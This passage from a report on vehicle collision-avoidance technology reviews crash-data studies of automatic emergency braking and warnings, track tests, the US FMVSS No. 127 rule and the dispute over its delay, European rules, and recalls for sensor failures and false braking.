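The January 2025 study covers 98 million vehicles of 168 models, from model years 2015 to 2023. The researchers matched them by vehicle identification number with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023. They identified 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles, of which 2.1 million were in crashes relevant to the features studied.

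The 95% confidence interval for AEB is 48% to 50%. With so many crashes in the data, chance adds little error, and the biases described above matter far more.

AEB seems to have improved. The estimated reduction in crashes rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

This improvement is less certain than the overall result. Few new cars lacked AEB by 2020, so the researchers had almost nothing to compare the newest cars with. Newer cars also tend to crash less for other reasons. To account for this, they measured the trend among unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019, assumed it continued, and subtracted it. If the assumed trend is wrong by 2% a year, the estimate for a 2022 car could be 49% instead of 52%, which would halve the improvement.

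AEB was less effective for older drivers, male drivers and fleet vehicles. It was also less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on curves, at intersections and on roads with low speed limits. An earlier PARTS analysis gives a sense of the size of these differences. Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, estimated the following reductions for cars with both FCW and AEB:

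| Condition | Reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 42% | 50% in daylight |
| Wet road | 44% | 49% on a dry road |
| Curved road | 34% | 50% on a straight road |
| Driver aged 75 or over | 34% | 49% overall |
| Speed limit under 25 mph | 24% | 49% overall |

Sensor limits could explain the result for curves, because on a bend the car ahead may be outside the sensors' view or appear to be in another lane. The result for low speed limits may be partly artificial, because some systems don't activate at very low speeds and minor crashes are less likely to be reported to the police. The other differences could also have more than one cause. For example, older drivers may switch AEB off more often or have different kinds of crashes.

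AEB helped full-size pickups less than other vehicles. Even with heavy-duty pickups excluded, its effectiveness fell by about 4% for each extra 1,000 pounds of rated weight. AEB was also less effective at preventing crashes into motorcycles, buses and large trucks than into cars, perhaps because the software recognises them less reliably, although the samples were small. Vehicle models that failed NHTSA's braking tests did worse on the road, so the tests reflect at least part of AEB's real-world performance.

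PARTS's August 2026 study looked for conditions where AEB works less well by comparing the share of striking vehicles that had it. If AEB worked equally well everywhere, that share should be similar in every condition, after allowing for who drives these cars and where. It was unusually high among older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads. AEB probably prevents fewer crashes on snow, rather than causing them, because a car may not be able to stop in time even when the system detects the danger.

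### Injuries

When AEB cannot prevent a crash, it often reduces the speed of impact, so it might reduce injuries more than crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) tests this with the same vehicles and crash records. The table gives the estimated reduction in relevant crashes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | All relevant crashes | Suspected injury or death | Serious injury or death |
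|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian AEB | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane departure warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | 4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 11% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

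(For pedestrian AEB, "all" means crashes with at least a possible injury, because police reports miss many of the others.)

The researchers compared each group of injury crashes with the same control crashes, regardless of how severe the controls were. Comparing serious crashes only with serious controls would hide part of the benefit, because a system that turns a serious crash into a minor one removes it from the count of serious crashes. The method cannot separate crashes that AEB prevented from those it made less severe, so each injury estimate combines the two.

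AEB reduced injury crashes more than crashes in general, as expected, but reduced the most serious ones by a smaller, though still large, 42%. Police classed nearly 90% of the crashes in the study's middle group, "moderate or worse", as suspected minor injuries, for which the reduction was 57%. The most serious crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, and AEB may be unable to brake soon enough.

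Police officers at the scene, not doctors, assigned the injury categories. There were too few deaths to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone, so PARTS plans to use a national database of fatal crashes to do that. Until then, it is reasonable to infer that AEB saves lives from the 42% reduction for serious injuries and deaths combined, but that figure is not an estimate of the reduction in deaths alone.

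The November study's results section gives a rise from 45.5% to 51.6% across model years, close to the January figures, while its summary gives 44% to 53%. For serious and fatal crashes, the estimate rose from 36% to 44%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### The carmakers' part in the research

Nine of the companies whose products PARTS evaluated supplied the data on equipment. Their employees also helped choose the questions and direct the work, which is a conflict of interest.

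Several safeguards limit carmakers' influence on the findings. The crash records come from NHTSA and the Michigan State Police, so carmakers cannot leave out unfavorable crashes. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation holds and analyzes the pooled data and does not share it with the individual companies. NHTSA shares control of the partnership, and the University of Michigan advises on methods. The reports also include unflattering results, such as the tiny effect of lane systems.

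To protect manufacturers, PARTS publishes no result that could identify one of them, and it requires data from at least three companies for each type of vehicle. The average of 49% may therefore include both excellent and poor systems, and buyers cannot find out which are which.

The best reason to trust the result is that a 2017 study by Cicchino at IIHS, which insurers fund, independently found almost the same reduction: 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes in cars with FCW and AEB. She studied older cars and used a different method, comparing crashes per insured vehicle per year.

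### Pedestrians, lanes and blind spots

The evidence is much weaker for the other features. The raw reductions below come from the crash counts in the January study, calculated the same way as the 58% for AEB.

| Feature | Raw reduction | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| AEB | 58% | 49% (48 to 50) |
| Pedestrian AEB | 26% | 9% (3 to 14) |
| Lane departure warning only | 8% | 2% (−1 to 5) |
| Warning and lane keeping | 32% | 5% (3 to 8) |
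| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | 40% | 4% (1 to 8) |

Most of the raw effect of AEB remains after the adjustment, but nearly all of the effect of lane keeping disappears. Cars with lane keeping therefore differ from cars without it in ways that affect crashes far more than lane keeping does. A small error in the adjustment could eliminate the remaining 5% or double it, and the confidence intervals do not cover that kind of error because they reflect only chance.

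The control crashes, in which the car is hit from behind, also work less well as a comparison for lane systems. Cars tend to run off the road in rural areas with high speed limits, whereas rear-end crashes are more common in traffic. Someone who drives mostly on country roads therefore has many chances to run off the road but few to be hit from behind.

The PARTS team found that pedestrian AEB reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%. Aukema and colleagues had found no detectable effect in the earlier, smaller dataset. In 2022 Cicchino reported a reduction of about 27% in pedestrian crashes, but found no evidence that the systems worked on unlit roads at night, at speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. The PARTS team looked for similar differences and found none, but with only 4,168 relevant crashes among equipped cars, it could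 easily have missed them. The two studies covered different models and adjusted for different factors, so the true average could lie anywhere between their estimates. Both support some benefit, but neither suggests that pedestrian AEB is nearly as effective as AEB for cars.

Lane departure warning alone had no statistically significant effect in any PARTS study. Adding lane keeping produced a small reduction, and adding lane centering did not clearly change the total number of crashes. IIHS had earlier linked lane departure warning to 11% fewer single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes. PARTS counted only single-vehicle crashes because police records don't show which of two cars left its lane. It may therefore have missed part of the benefit.

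Blind spot warning has received less attention. IIHS found 14% fewer lane-change crashes in cars that had it.

### Warnings without braking

Aukema and colleagues provide the best estimate of the effect of FCW alone in cars. Their data cover 47 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2020 and crashes in 13 states.

| Front-to-rear crashes | FCW alone | FCW with AEB |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16% (13 to 20) | 49% (48 to 50) |
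| With any injury | 19% (13 to 25) | 53% (51 to 54) |
| With serious injury or death | 21% (−7 to 41) | 42% (33 to 50) |

If the two groups of cars are otherwise comparable, adding AEB to FCW prevents 39% of the crashes that would still happen with FCW alone (1 − 0.51 / 0.84). Cicchino (2017) estimated crash reductions of 27% for FCW alone and 50% for FCW with AEB. The two studies' estimates are close for the combined system but differ for FCW alone, perhaps because carmakers chose different alerts and thresholds, or because the cars with FCW alone were a small and unusual group.

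A 16% reduction is far smaller than the roughly 80% reduction from an early warning in the simulator experiment described earlier, but every emergency in that experiment began while the driver was looking away.

A newer estimate for cars is unlikely. PARTS dropped FCW alone from its 2025 studies because so few recent models have it without AEB.

Warnings alone seem to be much more effective in heavy trucks. USDOT's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025) summarises research on about 25,000 trucks, mostly tractor-trailers, that 62 companies operated between 2017 and 2019. Cameras recorded the crashes. The researchers did not need control crashes because they knew each truck's mileage. Trucks with FCW had 22% fewer crashes per mile and 44% fewer rear-end crashes. For AEB, the reductions were 12% and 41%.

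These figures do not show that warnings work better than braking. If FCW cut all crashes by 22% solely by preventing 44% of rear-end crashes, then rear-end crashes must have been half of the total. The same calculation for AEB gives only 29%. If the FCW and AEB trucks were compared with the same group of trucks, at least one of them must also have had a different rate of other crashes, which neither system is designed to prevent. The discrepancy could be due to chance, or to safer routes or better-trained drivers at the companies that bought FCW.

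AEB had intervened in 43% of the rear-end crashes that still happened. Both systems were associated with the truck losing more than half its speed between the intervention and the impact. Halving the speed of a truck, which can weigh 80,000 pounds, removes three-quarters of its kinetic energy.

A larger dataset, described in USDOT's *Empirical Study Found Trucks with Lane Departure Warning Technology Had 21 Percent* (2024), covers 54,250 trucks from 117 fleets and 5.72 billion miles. Compared with trucks that had no assistance features, those with FCW had a crash rate about 30% lower, and those that also had AEB had a rate about 40% lower. Trucks with lane departure warning crashed 21% less often than those without it.

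That last figure is suspiciously high, because it covers all crashes and a lane warning can affect only some of them. The trucks ranged from model year 2005 to 2021, and the newer ones presumably had more assistance features, better brakes and better stability control. The truck studies are reasonable evidence that FCW helps professional drivers, but they probably overstate the size of the benefit.

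### Why some estimates are much smaller

SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, reviewed the evidence on driver assistance systems for the Dutch road authority. Its report, *Veiligheidseffecten van geavanceerde rijhulpsystemen (ADAS)* (De Winkel, 2024), compiled figures, mostly from real crashes, on how crash numbers differ between vehicles with and without these systems. According to eDriving, a driver-training company, the review found that FCW reduces crashes by about 12% to 13% and AEB by about 11%.

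The 11% and 49% figures probably differ because they are percentages of different totals. The 49% figure, from PARTS, covers only crashes in which the car hits the vehicle ahead. If those are a quarter of all crashes, preventing 49% of them reduces the total by about 12%.

The share is even lower in the PARTS data, where only about 8% of the 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles struck the one ahead in a two-vehicle crash. This is partly because PARTS excluded pile-ups and counted the struck cars too. By that measure, AEB prevents only about 4% of all the crashes a car is involved in, so 11% is not a low figure.

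The review's finding that FCW did slightly better than AEB is stranger, because cars with AEB nearly always have FCW too. The review combines studies with different vehicles, countries and definitions, so the FCW studies may have covered more favourable cases. Comparisons within a single dataset are more reliable for this question, and both Aukema and colleagues and Cicchino found a large advantage for automatic braking.

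PARTS notes that the Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate, found that some systems reduce insurance claims for injuries to other people by up to 24%. These claims include crashes that the systems were never meant to prevent, but they also include incidents that the police never recorded.

### Is there crash evidence for the newer AI predictors?

None of these studies provides evidence that the predictors described in this report prevent crashes. PARTS recorded whether a car had AEB, but not how the AEB worked, and it did not separate systems with only a camera from those that also use radar. Its crash data end in September 2023, before the first BADAS paper and nearly all the other predictors were published. Better learned recognition may explain part of the improvement between the 2015 and 2023 models, but better radar, earlier braking or wider speed ranges may also explain it.

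The 49% figure is therefore not evidence for a dashcam that predicts crashes from video. The dashcam only warns, so the 16% for FCW alone is a more relevant comparison, although FCW uses a different technology. Robotaxis use learned predictors, but their crash rates reflect everything the vehicle does, including how fast it drives.

A proper test would be feasible. A fleet operator could install the same device in every vehicle, switch on the warnings in a random half, and compare crashes per mile. Random assignment would remove the bias that arises when those who buy the system differ from those who don't. The trucks in the larger study had about 1.8 crashes per million miles. At that rate, detecting a 20% reduction with reasonable confidence would take roughly 640 crashes, or 350 million miles of driving. Nexar's cameras record that many miles in less than four months. Detecting a 10% reduction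 would take more than four times as many miles, which a large fleet could still drive.

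## How are these systems tested and regulated?

A system must be on the road for years before crash records can show whether it works. To assess new cars sooner, regulators and safety organisations drive them at a dummy on a closed track. Most of these tests examine automatic emergency braking (AEB). Fewer assess the warning separately, and none of the tests described here covers the newer models that predict crashes from video.

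### A track test, step by step

AAA's *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024) compares three SUVs from model years 2017 and 2018 with the 2024 versions of the same models. The procedure is typical:

1. The testers place a soft, car-shaped target on a low robotic platform. Cameras and radar detect it as a car, but hitting it does little damage.
2. They fit the test car with a high-precision satellite receiver, a sensor that records any force on the brake pedal, cameras and a data recorder.
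3. A driver approaches the stationary target in a straight line at a set speed and does not brake.
4. The run counts as a success if the car stops without touching the target. If it hits the target, the recorder gives the impact speed.
5. The testers repeat the run, then move to a higher speed.

| Speed | Collisions avoided, 2017–2018 cars | Collisions avoided, 2024 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | 73% | 100% |
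| 25 mph | 47% | 100% |
| 35 mph | 33% | 100% |

The percentages are consistent with 15 runs at each speed, or five per car. A perfect score in 15 runs is good but not conclusive, because a system that failed 10% of the time would still pass all 15 about one time in five. The older cars had covered 72,000 to 113,000 miles and the new ones less than 5,000, so wear may explain part of the difference.

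AAA then tried higher speeds with four cars that had avoided the target at lower ones. Three of the four avoided it at 45 mph, but none of those three did at 55 mph. With braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and 38 metres from 55 mph. At the higher speed, the system therefore has to detect the danger with enough confidence to brake hard from almost five times as far away.

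### What a track test cannot show

Track tests usually use a dry, straight road, clean sensors, and a target whose shape the manufacturer knows in advance. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the system will work in conditions that differ even slightly.

In AAA's intersection tests of November 2026, mentioned earlier, all four cars passed the standard left-turn test, but three crashed when an oncoming car turned into their path, Automotive Fleet reports. In standard left-turn tests, the car under test is usually the one turning. At 10 mph it can stop in little more than a metre. A car going straight at 30 mph needs 11 metres, and its software may have no sign of the turn until the other car starts to cross. Carmakers may also have tuned their systems to the standard test.

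Even so, the result is an improvement. In AAA's 2022 tests, every intersection run ended in a crash. AAA's *Braking Bad* (2022) tested side-impact crashes and left turns in front of oncoming traffic, which together accounted for 39.2% of deaths in a large class of crashes between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020. (The class excludes crashes in which the striking vehicle first skidded or left the road.)

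Track tests are also unlikely to reveal rare errors. A car that brakes for no reason once in 10,000 miles would almost certainly pass a few short false-alarm test runs. The driver in an AEB test deliberately does nothing, so the test cannot show whether a real driver would have responded to the warning.

Despite these limits, track results do have some relation to safety, since models that failed NHTSA's braking tests also did worse on the road.

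### Simulated crashes and recorded driving

Simulation can cover many more situations than track tests. Researchers use skid marks, damage and recorded data to work out how each road user moved in a real crash, then simulate the crash with a model of the warning or braking system added. Repeating this for hundreds of crashes gives an estimate of how many the system would have prevented.

Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h (31 mph) hit a pedestrian, without braking, 1.2 seconds after the pedestrian stepped out from behind a van. If AEB takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops with less than half a metre to spare. If it takes 0.5 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at 22 km/h (14 mph). Many simulations also assume that the sensors recognise the pedestrian as soon as they have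 a clear view, but they may fail to do so. Simulating a warning also requires an assumption about how quickly the driver reacts.

Replay, which means running the software on recordings of ordinary trips, is better for measuring false alarms, as it is for the video-based predictors described earlier. To show with 95% confidence that false braking happens less than once in 100,000 miles, testers need about 300,000 miles of recordings with no false braking. A carmaker's test fleet could cover that distance, but no track programme could. Because the recorded traffic cannot react to the car's braking, replay doesn't show whether the car behind would have stopped in time.

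Simulation and replay supplement track tests but don't replace them. Carmakers run most simulations and replays themselves and publish little of that work, whereas an outside organisation can repeat a track test on any car it buys.

### Vans and work pickups

In October 2026, IIHS (2026) published its first crash-avoidance ratings for commercial vehicles, using the same tests and standards as for passenger cars. The table shows the results for the 11 models.

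| Rating | Vehicle-to-vehicle test | Pedestrian test |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 2 |
| Acceptable | 1 | 3 |
| Marginal | 2 | 4 |
| Poor | 7 | 2 |

The vehicle-to-vehicle test uses a car target and a motorcycle target, and also checks whether the system warns of a semitrailer. Systems had the most trouble with the motorcycle, and several neither warned nor slowed down in most of the motorcycle runs. Others braked well at most speeds with both targets but lost points because their warnings came too late.

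In the pedestrian test, several vehicles had more trouble with a child in daylight than with an adult at night. Some detected the child dummy at a distance but lost it as they got closer. IIHS suggests that a tall front end may block the view of the short dummy from the sensors, which sit near the rear-view mirror. Some vehicles did much worse at night with low beams than with high beams.

The Chevrolet Express 2500 and GMC Savana 2500 vans got poor ratings in both tests because they have no AEB, only an optional forward collision warning (FCW). Their maker, General Motors, signed the voluntary AEB pledge in 2016. At least one other model did well in each test, which suggests that a vehicle's size does not prevent good performance.

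### The American standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 is much stricter than the pledge. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 to carry out a 2021 law that requires FCW and AEB on all new passenger vehicles. The standard covers vehicles rated at up to 10,000 pounds, so it would not apply to the heavier pickups in the IIHS tests. The Department of Transportation planned a further AEB proposal for heavy trucks, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*.

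| | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which the system must warn and brake | 6 to 90 mph | 6 to 45 mph |
| Result required in track tests | No contact, at speeds up to 62 mph | No contact, in daylight and darkness |

The system must operate above 62 mph, but no track test checks whether it avoids a crash at those speeds. In some test runs, a robot presses the brake pedal to check that the system adds force when a driver brakes too gently.

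Two further tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches at roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. Automatic braking must not decelerate the car at more than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity in either test. The standard also requires a warning light if the system detects a fault or a blocked sensor, and it bans any switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off.

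NHTSA argued for the rule mainly on the grounds that neither the pledge nor its own ratings programme, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), tested systems at the speeds where most serious crashes happen. The text of the rule, attached to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025), also notes that 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

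### The dispute over contact

In June 2024, several carmakers and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. They argued that no car could reliably avoid all contact in every test. The best car in NHTSA's 2023 research avoided contact in every test except three of the five in which the car ahead braked, and in those three it hit the target at about 3 mph or less. It also cost less than the average new car. But the Alliance argued that one car's partial success did not make the requirement practicable for the whole industry.

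Small variations in timing make avoiding contact harder. The Alliance pointed out that the time to collision (TTC) at which three cars started to brake varied by at least 0.15 seconds in NHTSA's tests. At 25 mph, a car that brakes 0.15 seconds too late travels an extra 1.7 metres. If it would otherwise have stopped just short of the target, it hits the target at about 12 mph. To pass every time, a manufacturer has to make its system brake earlier than the average run requires.

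The carmakers asked for a pass mark such as five successes in seven runs. A car that hit the target in one run out of five would then pass a given test about 85% of the time, which is hard to accept for a safety standard. But if a single contact meant failure, a car that avoided contact 99% of the time would have a 26% chance of failing over 30 runs. NHTSA (2024) rejected the request and said each carmaker is responsible for the variation between its own cars.

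Toyota and Volkswagen also wanted NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h (6 mph). NHTSA replied that even an impact at up to 5 mph has a 75% chance of causing a pedestrian a minor injury and a 1% chance of causing a serious or worse one. It estimated that the change would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death a year, equal to about 5% of the monetary value of the rule's pedestrian benefits. The dispute is therefore about how much false braking would result from requiring cars to avoid all contact to secure that 5%.

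Carmakers argued that systems will have to brake earlier, on less certain predictions, and so will more often brake when there is no need. This is plausible, for the reasons given in the discussion of braking and swerving, unless sensors and software improve enough to compensate. Nobody has measured how large the increase would be. NHTSA called the argument speculative because the petitioners had no data on this. But NHTSA had no such data either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that the rate of false braking would stay the same as in current cars. It considered this assumption reasonable because the estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, and said that it could deal with faulty systems through recalls.

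In the Alliance's own simulation of a pedestrian appearing from behind an obstruction, the car would have to respond within 0.35 seconds in one version of the test, faster than a human driver following behind could react. The following driver would not necessarily crash, because under the stopping-distance rule a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react is safe at a distance of 1.5 seconds or more. Drivers who follow more closely, as many do, are at risk whether or not the pedestrian is real.

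A system that only warns the driver cannot pass one of the tests. Both cars travel at 50 mph, 12 metres apart, and the one ahead brakes. If it slows at 5 metres per second squared and the test car can brake at 8, the test car must be braking fully within about 1.3 seconds of the car ahead starting to slow. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond would hit the car ahead even if the alert sounded as soon as that car began to slow.

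### The proposed delay

In November 2024, NHTSA made small changes to the rule but kept the no-contact requirement. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without improving safety much. The Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. In February the court granted the government's request to put the case on hold while the Department of Transportation reviewed the rule. The case was still on hold in April 2026.

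On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032 instead of 2030. The change is still a proposal, although NHTSA's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests it is final. The proposal is open to comment for 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts a final rule that changes it.

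NHTSA's stated reason is that model year 2025 vehicles did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary NCAP tests. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The announcement gives no figures, but the failures AAA found at 55 mph are consistent with this result. In 2024, however, NHTSA had argued that the deadline was realistic, citing IIHS tests in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target in every run at 43 mph rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

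Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of consumer, medical and safety organisations and insurers, argues that carmakers already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. The group also finds it odd that the government is delaying the rule while speeding up approval of automated vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

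The 90% figure is a weak argument, because a system can count as AEB and still fall far short of the standard. The argument about time is stronger, but test failures in 2025 models show only that many cars do not comply yet, not that they couldn't by 2029. NHTSA itself said in 2024 that the rule was meant to force the technology to improve. If NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year is right and no car complied early, two more model years without the standard would lead to roughly 720 more deaths over those cars' time on the road. The real number would probably be lower, since some carmakers will be ready sooner.

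The proposal could affect the requirements as well as the date. NHTSA is asking for data on whether the requirements are practicable and on false and unexpected braking, which was the evidence missing from the 2024 dispute. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wants the requirements left as they are.

### Europe and the United Nations

The European Union has required AEB that reacts to vehicles on all new cars since July 2024, and AEB that reacts to pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. The technical requirements come from UN Regulation No. 152, which Australia also uses, and are easier to meet than the American ones. In the versions now in wide use, a car must avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to about 40 km/h (25 mph). Above that, up to 60 km/h (37 mph), it may hit the stationary car, but only at a reduced speed. The regulation also allows some failed runs, up to 10% in the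 tests with cars and pedestrians, which is similar to what carmakers asked for in the United States. Drivers may switch the system off, but it comes back on when they next start the car.

Europe already has a modest requirement in force, while the United States has a demanding one that won't apply for years. Euro NCAP's star ratings partly make up for Europe's lower legal minimum by giving carmakers a commercial reason to exceed it. They also cover situations, such as crossing and turning traffic, that FMVSS No. 127 does not test.

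The programmes differ most in how they treat the warning itself:

| Programme | What counts for braking | What counts for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS No. 127 | No contact at up to 62 mph | A sound and a visual signal that meet set specifications |
| UN Regulation No. 152 | No contact at up to about 25 mph, then a limit on impact speed | An alert at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, if the system can predict the collision that early |
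| Euro NCAP | Points for avoiding the target or hitting it more slowly | In some tests, whether a robot that brakes 1.2 seconds after the alert avoids the crash |
| IIHS | Speed reduction with car and motorcycle targets | Whether the alert comes early enough, including for a semitrailer |

Under the American standard, a car could warn too late for any driver to react and still pass by braking automatically in time. Euro NCAP tests the warning better because it uses a robot that reacts 1.2 seconds after the alert, so the result depends on when the alert sounds. If the robot brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 50 mph, the alert must come at least 2.6 seconds before impact for the car to stop in time. But because the robot always reacts, the test cannot show whether drivers would misunderstand, ignore or turn off the alert.

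NHTSA added FCW to its ratings programme, NCAP, in model year 2011. In May 2026 it proposed adding automatic reverse braking as well, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Eyes Pedestrian Braking Scores for New Cars* (2026). To earn credit, a car would have to sound a warning before it braked and avoid hitting adult and child dummies behind it.

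## How do these systems fail?

A collision warning system can miss a real hazard or react when there is none. Defect records contain many more cases of needless braking than of missed hazards, partly because drivers are more likely to notice and report needless braking. A driver who brakes in time for a hazard the system missed may never know that it failed. Complaint counts are therefore poor evidence of how common missed hazards are.

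### A case from each stage

Sometimes the sensor fails to detect the hazard. In 2026 Autocar recalled 189 trucks because the winter front, a grille cover that keeps the engine warm, interfered with forward collision warning (FCW). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 26V215* (2026) lists 28 trucks as fixed by mid-July, about seven weeks after Autocar began notifying owners.

Software can also misidentify what a sensor has detected. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes an investigation of about 250,000 of Daimler's Freightliner and Western Star trucks, which may brake for an obstacle that isn't there. Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of these events were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system had similar failure rates, while Wabco's OnGuard system had a significantly lower claim rate on trucks of the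 same models and years. This suggests that the braking system, rather than the roads or drivers, causes the errors, unless the fleets that chose OnGuard report problems less often. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) shows that the agency was still requesting information from Daimler in April 2026.

Wrong forecasts are harder to find in recalls of ordinary cars, whose systems mostly use simple forecasts. The clearest case involves two Waymo robotaxis that hit the same pickup within minutes of each other in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes, and Waymo's software mispredicted the pickup's movement. Waymo updated the software and recalled 444 vehicles.

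Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles in May 2026 because of the threshold at which they brake automatically. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), Hyundai explains that its camera software was "conservatively tuned" and could brake earlier than the driver expected. The company had received 376 reports. In four of them, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly causing four injuries.

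Hyundai reproduced the problem in June 2025 and proposed a service campaign to NHTSA in March 2026. It decided on a recall in May, after feedback from the agency. The new software changes when the car brakes and how close it gets to the vehicle ahead before braking. Hyundai did not estimate in its filing how the change affects braking in real emergencies.

Finally, the system may not warn or brake at all. Ford recalled 339,619 vehicles in March 2026 because a camera computer could overload and reset while tracking many moving objects in dense traffic. Each reset could interrupt the rear camera image and several driver assistance features, and repeated resets could disable them persistently, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165* (2026). The failures occurred mostly in certain cities and in chauffeured cars, so the system was most likely to fail where it had the most people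 to detect. Ford had concluded in April 2025 that the problem was not an unreasonable safety risk, but it reopened the question after further talks with NHTSA and planned an over-the-air software update. It knew of no related crashes.

The Ford dashboard could display "Pre-Collision Assist Not Available", but International recalled trucks for a failure that came with no warning. Their main brakes might not activate when adaptive cruise control called for them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V084*.

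### Darkness, weather and reflective clothing

Reflective clothing, which pedestrians often wear at night so that drivers will see them, can make them harder for a car to detect. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 car models for IIHS. Each car drove at 40 km/h (25 mph) toward an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket over black clothing, or black clothing with reflective strips placed to highlight a walking person's movement. They ran the tests without street lighting and with two levels of it, supplied by light towers.

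| Result | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reduction: black clothing, no street lighting, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Speed reduction: the same, with high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Speed reduction: reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one run |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 84% | 88% | 2% |

A 68% speed reduction still means hitting the pedestrian at 8 mph. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), the Forester failed only once, in a run with reflective strips and weak street lighting, and even then it slowed by more than 80%.

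More light did not always help either. Claims Journal reports that the CX-5 slowed more for a dummy in black as the street lighting increased, but less for one in white. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or that the detection software may not handle variations in how pedestrians look at night well. The strips probably create a pattern of bright lines that doesn't look like the people in the training images. The Forester uses two cameras, which can measure the distance to an object before the software recognises it as a person. This may explain its better results, but the experiment did not test this, and three cars cannot represent the whole market.

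Rain can stop a system from detecting a hazard that it would detect in dry weather. In tests published in 2021, AAA simulated rain by spraying water on the windscreen, and cars hit a stationary target in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. The tests did not simulate a slippery road, so the results on a wet road could be worse.

A sensor with no internal fault can still locate objects wrongly if it is misaligned. If a repair leaves a radar unit pointing one degree to the side, an object 100 metres away appears about 1.7 metres from its true position, roughly half the width of a lane. With a two-degree error, the system could place a stopped car in the next lane and ignore it. Technicians therefore have to recalibrate many sensors after replacing a windscreen or repairing a bumper.

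### Braking for no reason

NHTSA usually starts an investigation of false braking with a preliminary evaluation and upgrades it to an engineering analysis if the concern remains. It had 278 complaints when it began investigating an estimated 1.73 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). When it upgraded the investigation in April 2024, it had 1,294 complaints, and Honda's own records brought the total to 2,876 reports. The agency also added newer cars, which raised the number of vehicles to about 3 million, going by the figures in CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*.

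NHTSA opened similar investigations into the Volkswagen Atlas (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2024) and the Honda Insight and Passport (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). The table compares them with the Hyundai and Daimler cases and with an investigation of Tesla's cruise control. Most of the crashes and injuries have only been alleged.

| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Crashes | Injury reports | Latest step |
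|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord, CR-V | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 | Software update, July 2026 |
| Hyundai Tucson, Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | 4 injuries | Recall, May 2026 |
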